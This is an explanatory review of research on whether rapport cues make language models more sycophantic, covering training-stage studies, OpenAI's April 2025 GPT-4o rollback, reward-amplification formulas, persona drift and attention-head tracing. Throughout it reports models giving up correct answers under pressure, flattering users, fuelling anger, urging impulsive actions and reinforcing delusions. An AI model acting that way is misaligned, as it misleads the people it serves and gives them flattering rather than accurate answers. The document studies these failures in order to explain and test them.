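If a compliment did make a model approve the soup plan more often, there could be several reasons. The model might have learned from human writing that people oblige those who are nice to them, or learned in later training that agreeable answers earn approval. It might also just be continuing the warm tone of the conversation, without having learned anything about friends. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they differ on when the effect should appear and what should remove it.

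### Continuing the conversation as people would

A language model starts as a *base model*, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. This usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from example replies, and continues with training that rewards better replies over worse ones. According to the "parahuman" account, rapport effects come mainly from those original documents, where cooperation may often follow praise.

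If this account is right, compliments should affect the base model even before fine-tuning. The effects should also follow human patterns, including those that limit or reduce deference. Praise should affect the model's willingness to do favours more than its judgments, and long acquaintance might make it blunter.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts a dispute over whether base models are sycophantic. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large base models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor eliminated this tendency. In 2023, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

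Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) on multiple-choice questions and concluded that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. Every base model moved towards an answer that somebody had suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. But base models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained model gave up its answer more often than its base model did.

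This distinction explains some of the conflicting results, but not the one from OpenAI's models, because nostalgebraist and Perez both tested opinions stated in the prompt. That result may instead reflect differences between developers' base models.

Yao and colleagues also separated the influence of a suggestion from how firmly the model held its answer. They measured the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and defined

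push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model considers "not ready" 20 times as likely as "ready" for the soup plan, a lead of about 3 in natural log-odds. If the user's opinion reduces that lead by 2, the answer stays the same, but a model with a lead of 1.5 would switch. Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large, so an assistant may change fewer answers than its base model even if the user's opinion carries just as much weight.

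Some of a model's shift toward a suggested answer has nothing to do with deference. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. In the base models, the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of mentioning the option.

#### How human is a base model?

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a short moral story, then had the user either state the opposite opinion or make a neutral remark. The neutral remark matters because early models can change their verdict even when the user hasn't disagreed. At one pretraining checkpoint, OLMo 3 7B, an open model, changed the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

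Most of the models yielded to the user's opinion before post-training, but the timing varied. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra rate of switching rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after its developers introduced instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, the extra rate stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points.

A recent base model therefore doesn't reflect only human writing. If its training text includes exchanges with assistants, it may be imitating agreeable chatbots rather than obliging people. A fair test of the parahuman account needs checkpoints from before such data came in. It also needs rapport cues. These studies varied what the user claimed, who made the claim and how forcefully, but not how friendly the user was.

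### Learning that agreement earns approval

The classic evidence on approval is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024), which found that five assistants regularly gave way to users. GPT-4, for example, correctly named hydrogen as the missing element in sodium bicarbonate, but switched to nitrogen when the user tentatively suggested it.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had chosen the better reply. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. In a separate test, people and *preference models* (models that developers train to predict such choices) tended to prefer truthful replies, but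 sometimes chose well-written sycophantic ones instead.

When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The replies were more truthful when the preference model's prompt included a request for truthful answers.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described such a failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

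The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

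OpenAI also wrote that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for "how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". Neither statement indicates that friendlier users received more agreeable answers. The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a model more deferential to everyone, which is different from a positive Δ.

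#### Why friends need not get special treatment

A standard formula for this kind of training shows the difference. Suppose the model can either approve a plan or reject it, and approval earns an extra reward g. Training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. The best policy is then

odds of approving after training = odds before × exp(g / β)

If g is the same for friends and strangers, training multiplies the odds of approval by the same number for both groups. Say the model initially approves the bad soup plan 10% of the time for everyone, and the multiplier is 4. Approval rises to about 31% for everyone, and Δ remains zero.

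Now suppose the model has already learned from human text to approve the plan 14% of the time after a compliment. The same training raises the two rates to about 31% and 39%, roughly doubling the gap, even though it doesn't reward the model for favouring friends. Training can therefore amplify a difference the model first learned by imitation. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a related proof by earlier researchers that training on human feedback amplifies agreement when the starting model already links endorsing the user's view with high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both cause such increases.

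Training on user approval would make a model defer more to friendly users only if agreeing with them raised its reward more than agreeing with strangers did. This could happen if friendly users took criticism badly and gave it a thumbs-down. But they might also give a thumbs-up to almost anything, in which case agreeing with them would raise the reward less. Researchers could test this by having a preference model score an approving and a critical reply to the soup plan, with and without a compliment from the user. If the compliment widened the gap between the scores, the reward would favour deferring to friendly users.

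#### Agreement without approval

Much of the sycophancy in open models appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) scored three models after each training stage. The table shows the average percentage of sycophantic answers on several ELEPHANT measures.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
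| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 27 to 35 points, and preference training changed the scores by at most 4. Some of the increase may reflect a gentler manner, since receptive wording alone raises these scores. But on all three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, the fine-tuned models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

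Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training in one of the same models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they report that preference training more than doubled how often OLMo 3 7B gave in to a user. The results may disagree because the tests differ. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a version in which the user tells the model that its answer is incorrect and orders it to acknowledge the mistake.

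Human approval doesn't seem to explain that increase either. Training only on the "delta learning" subset of the data made the model even more sycophantic than training on the full data did. Blank and colleagues could predict a trained model's sycophancy from the sycophancy of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected replies. Of those two models, Qwen3-32B was more than ten times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. Yet *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* could not locate the sycophancy in the replies themselves, and filtering out 30,000 pairs reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly.

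A model might learn to yield more to friendly users from another model's replies. The habit could also be specific to one assistant. Huang and Cai tried to predict which moral stories a finished model would yield on under pressure, after accounting for those where its verdict changed without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the model's own preference-training checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different assistant built on the same base model removed only 19%.

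### A warm exchange that keeps itself warm

After twenty friendly turns, the model has written much of the text in its context. If its replies have been warm, another warm reply is a natural continuation, and bluntly telling the user that they lose a dollar on every bowl they sell may be a less likely one. If this explanation is right, a single compliment should have little effect. The effect should build up over the conversation and disappear if researchers replace the model's earlier replies with plain ones.

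In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model drifts from its default assistant persona during a conversation. They recorded the internal activations of three open models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and defined the axis as the direction from the average of these roles to the model's default persona. They then tracked the models' positions on this axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

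The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but barely predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. That would count against a self-sustaining exchange. However, a message about code looks very different from one about grief, so much of the prediction could come from the topic, which also stays the same from turn to turn.

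Drift away from the assistant persona isn't the same as deference. Pushing base models towards that persona made them describe themselves as friendlier, kinder and more helpful, traits that don't suggest resistance to a friendly user. But in some case studies, models that had drifted reinforced a user's delusional beliefs. None of the four kinds of conversation was ordinary friendly chat.

#### Cold personas that thaw

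Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether a model's tone lasts. They wrote a system prompt telling three models to be distant and impersonal, then ran 100 conversations of 100 turns each. An LLM judge scored the replies on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the prompt initially reduced empathic language compared with the default persona, and how much it rose over the conversation.

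| Model | Initial reduction | Rise over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.23 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 0.63 |

Models prompted to be sarcastic also became less so, although Gemini barely changed. The user's messages were fixed in advance and identical for every persona, so the drift cannot have been a response to users warming to the model.

In these results, even after dozens of cold replies, each model moved back towards its own default style, which for most assistants is fairly warm. This suggests that earlier replies are not the main influence on a model's tone. A friendly chat and a neutral one might therefore grow more alike over time, and rapport would then make less difference.

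#### A relationship that outlasts its prompt

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, found that a model's stance towards a user can persist after the prompt that established it is removed. Chen measured whether a model directs users towards other people or presents itself as their only support. Chen used system prompts to establish one stance or the other, then replaced them with a generic prompt and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale.

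The difference seems to have come from the conversation history. Deleting the turns that had shifted the stance undid the shift, while leaving them in and waiting had almost no effect. The stance stopped strengthening after about six turns. In short conversations, a single assertion lost about 80% of its influence with each turn.

Chen treats this stance as separate from agreement and praise, so the study does not show that a model that calls itself the user's only friend will also approve the user's business plan. The measure also works only at the extremes. Human raters agreed well on clear cases (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on the ambiguous replies in between, where ordinary friendliness would probably fall.

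The contrast with the cold personas may come from what the users said. In Reani's experiment, users said the same things to cold and warm models. In Chen's experiment, both the user's and the model's messages could differ between the two histories, so the user's dependence may have helped maintain the stance. If so, replacing only the model's replies would not remove the whole effect.

#### Where drift stops

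Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a simple model of drift that levels off. Let D be the distance between a model's behaviour and a reference. If the average change per turn is

ΔD = a + bD

with a positive and b negative, the distance grows until it reaches −a/b and then stays near that value. Their measurements fitted this pattern over short conversations, and reminding the models of the user's goal lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how closely models kept to a task, using GPT-4.1 as the reference, and warmth may behave differently.

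Warmth can escalate when both speakers are models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes Anthropic's observation that two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to symbolic messages, in more than 90% of their conversations. This may be because each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positivity. A human user who wants an answer about a bank loan is likely to interrupt that cycle.

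### What researchers have found inside models

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that turn a user's opinion into a wrong answer. They ran the same factual question with and without a mistaken opinion, copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the correct answer returned.

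In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to influence the final position in the prompt around layer 12, before the model retrieved an answer at layer 17. A small set of *attention heads*, components that move information between parts of the text, carried the opinion. On questions where the model had always given in, copying the outputs of four heads reduced sycophantic answers to 13.5%. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

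Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, or stated the opinion after the model had answered. When the user asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set was involved, and some of those heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This agrees with the behavioural evidence that following a user's opinion and backing down when the user expresses doubt are separate tendencies.

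The opinion heads already existed in the base model, and seven of the ten strongest were the same in both models. But the assistant's ten strongest had more than twice the effect in the assistant that they had in the base model, while the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. Post-training appears to have strengthened a mechanism the model had already learned. The comparison used a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)", so the assistant may respond more strongly to any claim in the prompt, not particularly to a user's.

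None of these studies of model internals traced the effect of a rapport cue. Chen and colleagues gave the model an opinion but no compliment or shared past, and they did not test extended dialogue. Lu's axis tracks the model's persona, and Bito's vectors capture the difference between public and secret votes. The same copying method would work well for studying rapport. Researchers could state the same opinion about the soup plan with and without a compliment, then copy only the opinion heads' outputs from the version without the compliment into the version with it. If that removed the compliment's effect, the compliment would be working by giving the user's opinion more weight, and if not, it would be working in some other way.

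### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

The most useful experiment would test the same rapport cues on checkpoints of one model, from early pretraining to the finished assistant. The table shows the results to expect if each mechanism acts alone.

| Test | Imitation of people | Reward for approval | Drift in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compliment, before any assistant data | Shifts the answer | No effect | Little effect |
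| The same compliment, before and after preference training | Similar push | Larger push afterwards, if agreeing with friends earned more | Little effect at either stage |
| A statement that user and model have talked for a year | May make the model blunter | More agreement, if agreeing with friends earned more | Little effect |
| Twenty friendly turns, with the model's replies made plain | Effect mostly remains | Effect mostly remains | Effect mostly disappears |

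The second row needs careful interpretation because training on approval can amplify an inherited effect. If a compliment made the early base model slightly more deferential and had a larger effect after preference training, both mechanisms would have contributed. If the effect first appeared during supervised fine-tuning, it most likely came from the example replies, just as warmth tuning made models somewhat more deferential without rewarding agreement.

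Researchers should compare how strongly a cue pushes the model at each training stage, not just how many verdicts change, because post-training makes a model's answers harder to change. They also need tests that a base model can handle. One base model in Yao's study stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so a twenty-turn conversation may be too much for many early checkpoints. A single compliment before a multiple-choice question is a more realistic first test.

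It would be especially informative if a model were blunter with old friends. People sometimes are, but a general reward for agreement would not readily produce this behaviour, and neither would a tendency to continue a warm conversation in the same tone. If an early base model complied more after praise but criticised the soup plan more plainly after being told it had known the user for a year, the best explanation would be that it was imitating human relationships.
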